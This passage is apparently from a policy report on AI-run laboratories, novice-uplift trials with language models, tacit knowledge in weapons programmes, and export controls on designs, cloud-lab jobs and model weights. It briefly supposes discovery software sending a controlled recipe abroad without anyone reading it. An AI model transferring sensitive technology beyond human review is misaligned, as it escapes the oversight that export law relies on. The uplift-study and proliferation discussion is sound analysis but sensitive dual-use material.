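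Governments are now paying for larger systems. The US Genesis Mission, which the White House launched by executive order in November 2025, aims to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific AI models, data sets and robotic laboratories. One of its 26 challenges is to build autonomous laboratories run by AI, and it has about two dozen industrial partners. The US National Science Foundation is also funding a test network of cloud laboratories. Europe has a strategy for AI in science, and Canada has the Acceleration Consortium in Toronto. The American programmes are recent, and so far they show more about what governments want than about what the laboratories can make.

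Private companies are building automated laboratories faster than public programmes can. Lila Sciences has raised about half a billion dollars for what it calls "AI science factories", and Periodic Labs raised $300 million in its first funding round to search for materials. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues note that several of the best-funded companies have published little peer-reviewed evidence. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether these companies' laboratories are better or worse than the public record suggests. An official trying to judge which materials such a company could make would have the same difficulty.

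Newer language models have mostly changed how experiments are planned and interpreted. Coscientist followed published chemistry in 2023, while the GPT-5 agents in the Berkeley battery laboratory proposed untried compositions. The roadmap likewise finds the most progress in software that coordinates experiments and in the connections between agents and their tools. However, *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review from early 2026, describes most work with language models on catalysts as proof of concept, on restricted tasks and with substantial human oversight.

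Reviews like these probably understate what current models can plan, because they describe older models that have since been replaced by better ones. Their descriptions of equipment are more reliable, since equipment changes more slowly. According to Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, most instruments still lack a standard way for software to control them, and robots and sample-handling systems remain inflexible, so a model may propose an excellent experiment that the laboratory's machines cannot perform.

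The division of labour therefore depends a good deal on the material:

| Material | Who designs or plans | Who makes the sample | Where people step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxide and phosphate powders that tolerate air (A-Lab) | Software, from a database of predicted crystals | Robots | Setting the selection rules, rescuing slow reactions, checking X-ray results |
| Battery materials that spoil in air (the later Berkeley laboratory) | AI agents, within limits that people set | Mostly robots | Sealing X-ray samples, some of the conductivity testing |
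| Small organic molecules by known reactions (Coscientist) | People choose the product, software plans the reaction | A liquid-handling robot | Stocking the solutions, moving plates |
| Antibody fragments and drug candidates (in the roadmap's examples) | AI agents, on problems that people choose | People | All the bench work |

### From a sample to a product

*From prediction to realization*, a review of AI for inorganic materials, reports that AI has identified millions of stable structures, of which several hundred had been made when the predictions came out. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, attribute this gap to scarce data and the difficulty of synthesis, and argue that AI will close it only in combination with deep chemical knowledge.

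Even a confirmed sample may be far from usable. The A-Lab counted a compound as made if it was the largest part of the product, and many samples contained substantial amounts of other substances. Such a sample shows that the compound can form, but a battery maker would need it to be nearly pure and consistent from batch to batch. Szymanski and colleagues expect longer heating and repeated grinding to give purer samples, but they did not test this in their 17-day run.

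Reliability also depends on the software. A language model can respond to the same request in different ways, and Coscientist's choice of ingredients varied between runs, although its chemistry remained sound. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues want laboratories to measure how much their results vary between runs, and list a shared benchmark for this as a new milestone. Until laboratories publish such figures, a high success rate on first attempts is weak evidence that a system could make the same thing a hundred times.

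Methods for checking the product are improving. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe a newer agent for the kind of X-ray analysis that went wrong at the A-Lab. It gives credit for plausible fits and flags cases outside its competence instead of forcing an answer. They also recommend checking an agent's conclusions against independent measurements that the agent does not control. For now, people do much of this checking, as when the A-Lab team went back over its X-ray patterns by hand.

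The A-Lab also makes only small quantities, several grams at a time, which is enough to build and test a small device. It ran its 353 recipes at a pace of about 21 a day. If each had yielded 5 grams, the laboratory would need about 26 years to make a tonne at that pace. A manufacturer would use larger furnaces instead of more robot arms, but a recipe that works in a crucible can fail in a large furnace because the powder heats less evenly.

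Szymanski and colleagues point out that solid powders suit manufacturing and scale-up, so a recipe from the A-Lab may be a better starting point than one that relies on delicate laboratory techniques. Automated laboratories could also test many variations of a recipe before anyone builds a plant. But neither the A-Lab nor Coscientist took a material beyond the laboratory, and people still have to find out why the first large batch differs from the laboratory sample.

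## Does automation replace the expertise that controls have relied on?

When a recipe that worked in a crucible fails in a large furnace, someone who has run furnaces before is most likely to find out why. Weapons programmes also need people with this kind of practical experience. Such people have always been scarce, which has slowed the spread of weapons even without government rules.

### Where the tacit-knowledge argument comes from

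The argument goes back to *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, a 1995 study by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. They define explicit knowledge as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or ..." (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). Anyone can store, copy or send it. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can.

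In an article for The Independent the same year, MacKenzie and Spinardi described how the physicists of the Manhattan Project misjudged their task. They expected the hard part to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

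This is why the study's title refers to "uninvention." If some of the knowledge exists only in people, a country that stops designing weapons can lose it, and a newcomer with a complete set of documents still has to rediscover part of it. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a country would need to build nuclear weapons, including physicists, chemists and specialists in materials and electronics, as well as uranium, money and a test site.

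A programme that has the documents but too few skilled people makes slower progress and seeks help abroad, where intelligence services may notice. Both happened with the network run by A.Q. Khan, who stole centrifuge plans from the European enrichment company Urenco for Pakistan and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Montgomery writes in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that the plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and came without the designers' reasons for choosing particular materials and dimensions. Montgomery cites Scott Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design, compared with an average of two years for countries that developed simpler machines themselves. Khan said his Iranian and Libyan customers lacked "the trained manpower or technical know-how". Because the customers' centrifuges used the same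 parts, American and British intelligence could follow a shipment from the factory to a ship bound for Libya, which led to its interception in 2003.

Kemp's figures also limit the argument, because if a country could develop a basic centrifuge in two years, its engineers must have learned the missing skill on the job. A shortage of skill can delay a program, but it has not stopped every determined state. North Korea, for example, was probably making its own centrifuge parts by 2009.

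### The case that AI weakens the barrier

A beginner can ask an experienced colleague what to do and what went wrong, and can sometimes hand over the work. AI systems and automated laboratories now offer some version of all three kinds of help.

Language models are strongest at answering questions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. On questions about troubleshooting experiments, human experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry, and the best models scored almost 90% higher. Models can also write a laboratory procedure in seconds, a task that takes an expert several hours. By mid-2025, some models had outscored experts on questions that include the kind of images a beginner might send from the lab.

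Diagnosing a failed experiment from a picture is close to what people usually mean by tacit knowledge. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, accept that AI models can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge. They cite a test in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, beat 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures.

Robots in the A-Lab and in cloud laboratories do part of the manual work. Someone with experience had to set up the machines, but later customers benefit from that experience without having to acquire it.

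Allison and Herzog (2025) make the strongest claim that automation could replace expertise. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, they say they think language models may soon substitute for the skilled staff that a nuclear weapons programme has always needed, and in the worst case could rival whole design teams within a few years. Nobody would have to build such a model for weapons work, because companies make more money from models that master mathematics, coding and science in general, and some weapons-related competence comes with that. Allison and Herzog concede that the models' expertise is often narrow and less reliable than a human researcher's.

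### The case that the barrier holds

Montgomery expects emerging technologies, including AI, to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. New users must first obtain a technology, then put it to work and fit it into their existing systems, while other governments try to contain the results. Cheap AI makes the technology easy to obtain, but most of the failures Montgomery describes come later, in countries that lack "absorption capacity", meaning the money, organisational maturity and ability to experiment needed to use an invention. Most kinds of personalist regime seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than other states but succeed less often, because they run their programmes badly.

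Allison and Herzog reply that Montgomery is generalising from hardware. General-purpose AI is already widespread, so most states probably have people who know how to use it, much as Ukraine had drone-racing hobbyists who became the core of its military drone operations. This is a good answer to the worry that a programme's staff would not know how to use the software. It is a weaker answer to concerns about factories and management, because even an excellent language model would not fix a badly run programme.

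But the Khan case may also be a poor guide to AI, because users can ask a model about things that stolen plans don't explain. The model can at least suggest why a designer chose one material over another, and revise its answer when a test fails.

The quality of a model's answer depends partly on its training data. Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, stress that AI tools need large amounts of relevant data, so they cannot directly affect any part of weapons development that nobody has digitised or automated. Tacit knowledge is hard to digitise almost by definition, and governments keep much of the written knowledge about nuclear weapons secret. Bajema and Zarka spent a year surveying and interviewing experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, many of whom advise governments. They concluded that AI was not yet causing a revolution in proliferation, and headed their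 nuclear findings "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". These findings rest on expert opinion from 2025, when there were few real cases to check it against.

Cloud laboratories do not remove the need for bench experience either. The customer still has to define the experiment. Brockmann and colleagues point out that the customer also cannot watch the work in person, which is how experienced researchers catch mistakes early, and that some techniques have no suitable robot yet. But they think cloud laboratories may reduce the need for bench experience in the longer term.

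Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that the cost of generating a hypothesis is approaching zero, while the cost of physically testing one will probably stay high without major investment in laboratories. Testing then becomes the bottleneck. However good its adviser, a programme that can afford only a few tests a month learns slowly from its failures.

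### What happened when novices tried it

A researcher writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work otherwise beyond them. High scores on written tests had left this question open, and previous public studies of hands-on work had been short or had ten participants or fewer.

In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site ran a much larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In it, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together stood in for a longer virology procedure. The organisers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading language models, with the models' safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use only the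 internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main measure. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a gap that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gap was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but that comparison is less reliable because people who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other.

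Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The data therefore fit anything from a modest reduction in success to more than a doubling. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by the trial's organiser, Active Site, expresses "some confidence there was not a large effect", which seems right for those models and those users. The trial is much weaker evidence that the effect was zero, because so few people finished the core tasks that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded with AI than without it.

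Manual skill was not always the obstacle, and AI did not reliably supply the knowledge that novices lacked. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, so online video had probably already made such skills easier to learn. The novices did worse than expected at assembling pieces of DNA, which begins with choosing the right ones on a screen. The models often gave them wrong sequences and ingredients. Participants with AI placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right materials.

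AI helped far more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices probably failed to use some of the models' good advice.

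The UK AI Security Institute found a similar benefit for writing laboratory procedures. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one compared with the internet group (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). When success is fairly common, the ratio of odds is noticeably larger than the ratio of success rates. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have, which is 2.7 times the rate.

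The UK AI Security Institute also reports that novices in its internal studies completed difficult hands-on laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their cell-growing task and did not find it. The institute has published few details of its studies, so it is hard to tell whether the tasks, the models or the participants explain the difference.

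All these trials used models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues, whose participants did everything by hand, warn against treating their result as a worst case and note that it does not cover models connected to tools that automate laboratory work. That combination matters most for an automated pipeline.

Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on AI's real-world help as mixed, since one study found substantial assistance and earlier ones found little or none. They are also very uncertain how much AI adds to biological and chemical risk, partly because researchers can only test harmless substitutes for weapons work and governments keep relevant data secret. Their report came out in the same month as the Active Site trial and seems to list it as a study that had not yet reported results. Those results probably would not have changed their description of the evidence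 as mixed.

### From biology to materials

Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial in materials science, and Bengio and colleagues note that even chemical risks have received less attention than biological ones. The good test scores carry over to materials science in part, since the UK AI Security Institute's questions included chemistry. Untrained people very likely have difficulty judging a model's answers in this field too. The disputed A-Lab results show that software can misidentify its own product, and that it may take a specialist to notice.

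The comparison with biology is weaker for manual work. The novices in Boston had to learn to handle liquids and keep cells alive, whereas robots in Berkeley already do most of the manual work for certain powders. A beginner with access to such a laboratory would need less dexterity than a beginner in biology. But the robots can do only what their builders planned for, so people had to finish two of the A-Lab's samples by hand.

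Unlike cells and viruses, materials don't multiply, so every extra kilogram needs more ingredients and more furnace time. A weapons programme that needs a material in bulk therefore depends on production engineers, whose skills none of these trials tested. For nuclear-relevant materials, models also have less to learn from where governments have kept the practical details unpublished. On this evidence, AI should erode the skill barrier first in designing materials and making small samples of familiar types, and last in production.

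### What changes for a state, and for a small group

A state usually has some engineers already, so automation mainly speeds up its work. It also has options that a small group lacks. Brockmann and colleagues think that a government with a small research team and no advanced laboratory could significantly expand its capacity for chemical or biological weapons by using a cloud laboratory, perhaps with a national university as cover. It could also buy a start-up for its know-how, or compel domestic companies to share theirs.

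States are more often held back by weak organisation, limited industry or lack of will than by a lack of expertise. Montgomery points out that Japan, Sweden, Switzerland and others explored nuclear weapons and went no further, apparently because they lacked a clear enough reason to continue. Better software would not have given them one. Allison and Herzog still see a risk, because a government once deterred by the complexity of the work might reconsider if it looked easier. The risk is greatest with a state that has the motive and the factories but too few specialists, and probably much smaller with one that lacks all three.

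A small group starts with less expertise, so the same advice could add more to what it knows. Brockmann and colleagues suggest that a cloud laboratory could reduce the number of qualified people such a group needs and shorten its development and testing cycles. The group would still have to obtain critical materials, pay for the work and turn a sample into a weapon. Experts and practised forecasters seem to have had barriers like these in mind when they considered the implications of a stronger result from the Active Site trial. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that they thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI.

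Small groups also differ in skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of capabilities and threats, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can evaluate the answers. Bengio and colleagues say it is still debated whether AI mainly makes existing experts more efficient or makes the work possible for beginners. A group with one competent chemist may therefore be a greater concern than a larger group with none, but no published bench trial seems to have tested people with that level of skill.

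## When does a design, a data set or a remote experiment count as an export?

A weapons programme short of engineers can get help from abroad without receiving any goods. A supplier can e-mail a design, train a visitor, or run an experiment and send back the data. Export law covers these intangible transfers, and governments have good reason to care about them. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), which is non-binding guidance for researchers, points out that someone who learns how to make a controlled machine can build as many as they want, while a buyer may be able to copy parts of it. Unlike a machine lent abroad, a file can hardly ever be recovered once it has been sent.

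Under EU law, exporting includes sending software or technology outside the EU by e-mail, telephone or any other electronic means, or "making available in an electronic form" such software or technology to someone outside the EU. A company that puts a controlled design on a shared server could be exporting it as soon as a partner outside the EU can open the file. The exporter is the person or company that decides to send the software or technology or make it available.

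### Technology, software and the tests that limit them

Export law defines "technology" narrowly. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which contains the November 2025 edition of the EU control list, defines it as the "specific information necessary" for the development, production or use of goods. Development means everything before serial production, including design concepts, prototypes and pilot production. Production covers the stages from engineering to quality assurance, and use covers operation, installation, maintenance and repair.

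The information can be technical data, such as blueprints, formulae, models and manuals, or technical assistance, such as training and consulting. The 2025 edition added "algorithms" to the examples of technical data, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821*. This makes clear that an algorithm can be technical data, but the algorithm still has to contain information that the rules cover.

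For most of the list, that means information "required" for a controlled item, which includes only the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or extending the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". The European Commission's guidance gives the example of a chip that converts analogue signals into digital ones and is controlled if it has a resolution of at least 16 bits and a speed above 65 million samples a second. A document on how to reach that speed does not contain the required technology if it leaves out how to reach the resolution. The guidance also lists documents that are generally too unspecific to count, such as safety data sheets, sales brochures and general descriptions of a process.

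Once information passes the test, it stays controlled even if a firm uses it to make an uncontrolled product. For example, if the same production technique could be used for a listed ceramic and an ordinary floor tile, a firm would still need a licence even if it mentioned only the tile.

The test is wider for reactors, enrichment plants and other items in the EU list's nuclear category. It covers technology "directly associated with" the goods, which is a broad description according to the guidance. Most dual-use materials with nuclear uses are in other categories, where the narrower "required" test applies.

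Software means one or more programs fixed in a tangible medium, such as a disk. A few entries name a particular kind of software, but many cover any software "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. In a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Kolja Brockmann explains that software can meet this test if it enables a specific function of the controlled item or lets the item reach specific technical parameters. Governments differ in how strictly they interpret the phrase.

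### Public information and basic research

Information in the public domain is generally exempt from export controls. In the EU, information is in the public domain if its owner has put no restrictions on its further dissemination. An article in a journal that charges for access still qualifies if anyone can pay to read it. Information does not qualify if its owner decides case by case who can see it.

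In the EU, intending to publish research does not exempt it from export controls. EU guidance gives the example of a researcher who wants to send an American journal an article containing controlled technology for developing signal analysers. The researcher has to contact the authorities first, and may have to cut the sensitive passages or apply for a licence. The same article might not need a licence under the US rules on dual-use items. According to Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, those rules treat a manuscript as published once the author submits it with the intention that it will become public if accepted.

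Most of the EU list also exempts software that anyone can buy from stock and install without much help from the supplier. For listed nuclear software, the exemption covers only the minimum code needed to install, run, maintain or repair equipment that already has an export licence.

Basic research is also exempt, but the exemption covers only technology, so a listed prototype or sample still needs a licence. The EU defines basic research as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim". The Commission suggests applying this definition with technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale that NASA developed to track how close an invention is to practical use. Results from levels 1 and 2 are generally exempt, results from levels 3 and 4 need a case-by-case decision, and results from higher levels are not exempt. Industry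 funding also counts against the exemption, because it often means that the funder wants a product.

Discovery pipelines are hard to classify under this definition. Their results are usually at an early stage, which favours the exemption, but a target property, such as the conductivity that the Berkeley battery laboratory wanted, looks like a practical aim. This is unlikely to cause problems for battery researchers, since most of their work has nothing to do with control lists. But someone who gave similar software a target taken from a control-list entry would have difficulty calling the work basic research.

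The American exemption depends more on how open the research is than on how practical it is. It covers research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, provided the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Berkeley Lab warns its staff that they can lose the exemption by signing a confidentiality agreement or letting a sponsor decide which results they may publish. A company that keeps its pipeline's results secret for commercial reasons would therefore normally not qualify, even if the science is fundamental.

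### Technical assistance and deemed exports

A person can export technology by explaining it. In the EU, advising a colleague at a foreign institute can be an export if the advice is specific enough to qualify as listed technology. Separate rules on technical assistance cover broader support, including repairs, testing and "any other technical service". These rules apply when the recipient intends to use the support in connection with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles that can carry them, or certain military purposes in countries under an arms embargo.

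The United States also regulates transfers to foreigners inside its own territory, through the deemed export rule. *§ 734.13 Export*, issued by BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that administers the dual-use rules, applies the rule to technology and to source code, the human-readable version of a program. The rule excludes object code, the version that a machine runs, so it can apply to showing a foreign colleague a program's source code but not to letting them run the program.

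BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* covers inspections that reveal controlled technology, as well as spoken and written exchanges. The *Deemed Export* page from SLAC, another US national laboratory, adds hands-on training with controlled equipment. Watching robot arms carry trays would not normally reveal much, but reading the file of instructions they follow might. Anyone who uses a password to cause a release needs the same authorisation as for exporting the information directly.

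The US deemed export rule does not apply to permanent residents or to people with certain protected status under immigration law, as the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* explains. The EU's dual-use rules have no equivalent. If a visiting researcher from outside the EU reads controlled technology on an EU campus, no export takes place until the researcher takes or sends it out of the EU.

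### The American rules on nuclear know-how

According to Stony Brook University's *Nuclear Export Control Regulations*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls exports of major nuclear hardware, components and material, while the Department of Energy controls exports of nuclear technology and services under rules known as Part 810. The department's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015) bases these rules on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and applies them to unclassified technology and assistance.

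Part 810 covers technical data and assistance for listed nuclear activities that relate to the direct or indirect production of special nuclear material, meaning plutonium, uranium-233 or enriched uranium. According to the Department of Energy's *Part 810 frequently asked questions*, a nuclear company's secrets are covered only if they concern one of these activities. Public information is outside the rules, so foreign tourists can visit an operating power reactor if the tour shows only what the general public may see.

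Some transfers have a standing authorisation. eCFR's *§ 810.6 Generally authorized activities* covers work in countries on an approved list and, under certain conditions, transfers to foreign nationals who work at US-licensed nuclear facilities. Neither authorisation covers sensitive nuclear technology. An employer therefore has to consider its staff as well as its customers. The Department of Energy's guidance is explicitly meant for anyone whose foreign employees need or have access to controlled nuclear technology.

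Part 810 defines assistance broadly. A copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile lists instruction, skills, training, working knowledge and consulting, plus any other assistance that the Secretary of Energy decides to include. If a company offered an automated design service for nuclear work, the Secretary could probably decide whether it was assistance without waiting for 48 governments to agree. Because Part 810 covers activities, a new reactor material would not be exempt just because no list described it. American companies are also responsible for their foreign subsidiaries and contractors as far as they control them.

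### The files in a pipeline

For dual-use materials, the outcome depends on which file is sent. In another version of the imaginary Morrow chamber example, governments have adopted the entry for ceramics with low wear and low density, and Sample 214 has a density of 3.9 grams per cubic centimetre, so the entry covers it. A European firm wants to send a foreign partner the files from the pipeline that found the sample.

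The firm starts with the general algorithm that chose each experiment, which could also help improve a battery or a cake recipe. SIPRI's 2026 analysis concludes that basic machine-learning algorithms would usually fail the "required" test because they have so many uses, even if a model trained with them is controlled. The firm can probably send this file without a licence.

Training data are harder to classify. Raw data have little use on their own, but people clean, select and label them for a purpose, and Brockmann suggests considering that purpose when classifying them. A table of published measurements on thousands of ceramics would be exempt as public information. The firm's unpublished tests of possible chamber linings, labelled by whether each one met both limits, would be much closer to controlled technology.

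A trained model can count as either software or technology. A model that predicts the density of any ceramic is hard to call "specially designed" for a chamber lining, but the case for control is strong if the firm trained it to propose ceramics that meet both limits in the entry. Brockmann observes that arms producers often build or commission their own data sets, which makes specialised models easier to identify. Off-the-shelf general models may still end up in military systems, but controlling all of them would seriously disrupt ordinary trade and AI development.

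Many pipelines now steer general models with written instructions, as the Berkeley battery laboratory did. A few pages of these instructions may contain more information about how to find a particular material than the model does, so officials would have to classify the instructions as well.

Brockmann's analysis covers algorithms, data and models. The files further down the pipeline raise different problems, though the same definitions apply.

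A candidate design gives the composition of Sample 214 and its predicted properties. Design data fall under "development", which suggests that the file could be controlled. But in the European Commission's example of a listed steel, research that describes the steel without detailed information on how to develop or produce it is not controlled. A bare composition may therefore fall outside the rules, even if a skilled ceramicist could work out much of the rest. There is also no proof that the material meets the control-list entry until someone makes it. The real material may differ from the prediction, as GNoME's predicted crystals showed, so a licensing officer would have to classify the design by its predicted properties.

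The synthesis plan is the clearest case. In the same steel example, the guidance treats a new production process as controlled if the steel it makes meets the thresholds, unless the process is already public or counts as basic research. The plan for Sample 214 would need a licence for the same reason, even if software wrote it. But if the density were 4.2, as in the original example, neither the ceramic nor the plan would be on the list. Rules on technology depend on a listed item, so any gap in a list of goods is also a gap in the controls on how to make them. A catch-all control could still apply to the plan.

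Whether experimental results are controlled depends on what they reveal. A statement that the sample lost 0.9 millimetres in the wear test is performance data, which the guidance generally considers too unspecific to be controlled. A file that links every recipe to its test score includes the successful recipe and should be treated like the synthesis plan. Records of failed attempts are harder to classify. They could save the partner months of work, but it is hard to argue that a failed recipe is "peculiarly responsible" for achieving anything.

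### A paint test in another country

Several of these files can cross a border during a single cloud laboratory job. In a 2025 SIPRI paper on cloud laboratories, Brockmann and colleagues divide such a job into steps and consider which export controls might apply at each. They write about chemistry and biology, but the steps are much the same for other work.

A paint company in Antwerp might hire a cloud laboratory in Pittsburgh to test which of five white pigments yellows least under strong light. Nobody would need a licence, because none of the pigments is on a control list and the customer has no connection to weapons. If the material, software or information were controlled, however, each step would come under a rule.

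**Contracting.** The company creates an account with its name, affiliation and payment details. It then uses a web browser to plan the test in the laboratory's software, which stays on the provider's servers (software as a service). Governments disagree about whether giving a foreign customer such access is an export. The EU definition includes making software available electronically, which could cover this access even though the customer never receives a copy. The American definition begins with "an actual shipment or transmission" out of the country, which is harder to apply to a program that stays in Pittsburgh.

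Even within Europe, governments interpret the same text differently. In its DIGITALEUROPE's *Proposed guidelines on export controls for intangible technology transfers* (2025), a technology industry group complains that the definition of an export is ambiguous and puts European firms at a disadvantage. AmCham EU's *Export controls in the context of cloud computing*, from a group that represents American business in Europe, wants the Commission to clarify what an export is in the cloud, who the exporter is and which activities are exempt. Both groups have a commercial interest in simple rules, but Brockmann and colleagues, who have no such interest, also find that states differ. (The same uncertainty affects access to AI models, including the Anthropic models that the US government restricted by order in 2026, which the next section covers.)

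The Pittsburgh staff may also help design the test. If the work were sensitive, officials would need to decide whether their help was technical assistance. Brockmann and colleagues think a purely automated service does not fit the usual definitions well, but advice from staff might.

**Sending samples.** The pigments travel by courier, so the ordinary rules on goods apply. The Belgian company would need a licence if the pigments were listed or if a catch-all control applied. If the laboratory used pigments from its own stock, the company would not be exporting goods from Belgium at this step.

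The company sends code that controls how the robots prepare the paint and how long they expose it to light. This transfers information out of the EU, and the company is the exporter. Brockmann and colleagues consider it possible but unlikely that such code would count as controlled technology in chemical or biological work. The likelihood must be higher if the job is to make a listed material, because the code then includes a recipe. Under the deemed export rule, letting a foreign employee in Pittsburgh read a controlled recipe could also require an American authorisation.

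**Interim data.** After two days the company sees that one pigment is yellowing quickly, and asks the laboratory to replace it. The data went from Pittsburgh to Antwerp and the new instruction went back, and each transfer could be a separate export. A licensing officer normally reviews a transfer before it happens, but in a self-driving laboratory nobody knows the next instruction until the previous result is in. A licence for the whole project would be more practical. EU law already offers one for large projects, although the officer would still have to approve a range of possible experiments in advance.

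**Results and products.** The laboratory sends a final report, perhaps with an analysis by a language model, and ships the painted panels back to Belgium. The panels are an export of goods, and this time the American laboratory is the exporter. The report is an intangible transfer, and the analysis may matter more than the measurements because it could explain how to improve the product. Brockmann and colleagues expect most of what cloud laboratories produce to be at readiness levels 1 to 3, and therefore possibly exempt as basic research. The Commission's guidance is stricter at level 3, where it calls for case-by-case decisions. Paint that a company is about to sell would be well above level 3.

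A cautious company could ask its national authority about each step, but the US government might give the American laboratory a different answer about the same transfer. Without clear guidance, some firms will probably apply for licences they do not need, and others will not realise that they are exporters.

### Proving a violation

A customs officer could open the parcel of pigments but would see neither the instructions nor the data. Brockmann notes in SIPRI's 2026 analysis that governments have to rely on other methods for intangible transfers, such as specialised audits and digital forensics. These usually happen after the transfer, when the recipient already has the file. (What laboratories can check before they accept a job is the subject of a later section.)

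Even with evidence of a transfer, a prosecutor may fail to get a conviction. According to the European Commission's guidance, exporting controlled technology from the EU without a valid licence is a violation, whoever the exporter is. But Brockmann and colleagues report that in many countries criminal liability requires proof that the exporter acted intentionally. They expect intent to be hard to prove when a person writes the first instructions and machines do nearly everything else.

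Suppose a company asks its software to find a harder ceramic, and after 300 experiments the software sends a foreign laboratory the recipe for one on an export control list. It would be reasonable to treat the company as the exporter, because it chose the goal and gave the software permission to contact the laboratory. Proving that anyone at the company meant to export a controlled recipe is much harder, because perhaps nobody read it before the software sent it. Under the EU definition, an exporter is a person or company that "decides to transmit" the technology, but it is unclear how this applies when a person approved the project and software chose each message.

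Brockmann and colleagues suggest that a prosecutor could more easily prove intent if a provider had given a customer specific help to avoid materials or tasks that would trigger extra checks. Governments can also inform cloud laboratories of their obligations in advance, so that a provider cannot later claim it didn't know about them.

Automated laboratories are useful to investigators because they record every action together with the data it produced. A chemist's notebook may leave out a failed attempt or an informal conversation, but a robot's log should show each instruction received, when it ran and the result. The log may also contain the target that someone entered at the start. If that target matches the thresholds in a control-list entry, it would be better evidence of intent than anything the robots did afterwards.

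The records are useful only if investigators can get them. In the paint example, they would be on servers belonging to the Pittsburgh laboratory or its cloud provider, while the company that wrote the instructions is in Antwerp. Belgian investigators would probably need American help to see the full log, and would first need a reason to ask.

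## Can export law reach access to an AI model itself?

In the paint example, the Pittsburgh laboratory's software stayed on its own servers, and it was unclear whether letting a Belgian customer use it counted as an export. In June 2026 the US government acted as though such access counts. The Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use two of its models, and within hours nobody could use them. The reported concern was hacking, not materials, but the same legal question would arise if someone abroad asked an American model to design a sensitive material.

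### From chips to model weights

Until then, US export controls on AI had applied almost entirely to advanced chips, as Rozenshtein points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Chips suit a control list because they are physical goods with measurable performance.

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to extend the controls to AI models. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) created a list entry for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy of the model. The entry covered models trained with an amount of computing above an adjustable threshold. Companies headquartered in listed countries could receive the weights without a licence if they met conditions on location and secure storage.

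The rule also extended US jurisdiction to some weights that foreign companies produced abroad, if their data centres ran on chips subject to US export controls. It covered fine-tuned and compressed versions of those weights too. Cloud providers were supposed to ask certain foreign customers who rented computers to train such a model whether they planned to export it.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule, which it argued would have "stifled American innovation". The list therefore had no entry for model weights when Commerce decided to act against Anthropic a year later.

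### The letter of 12 June 2026

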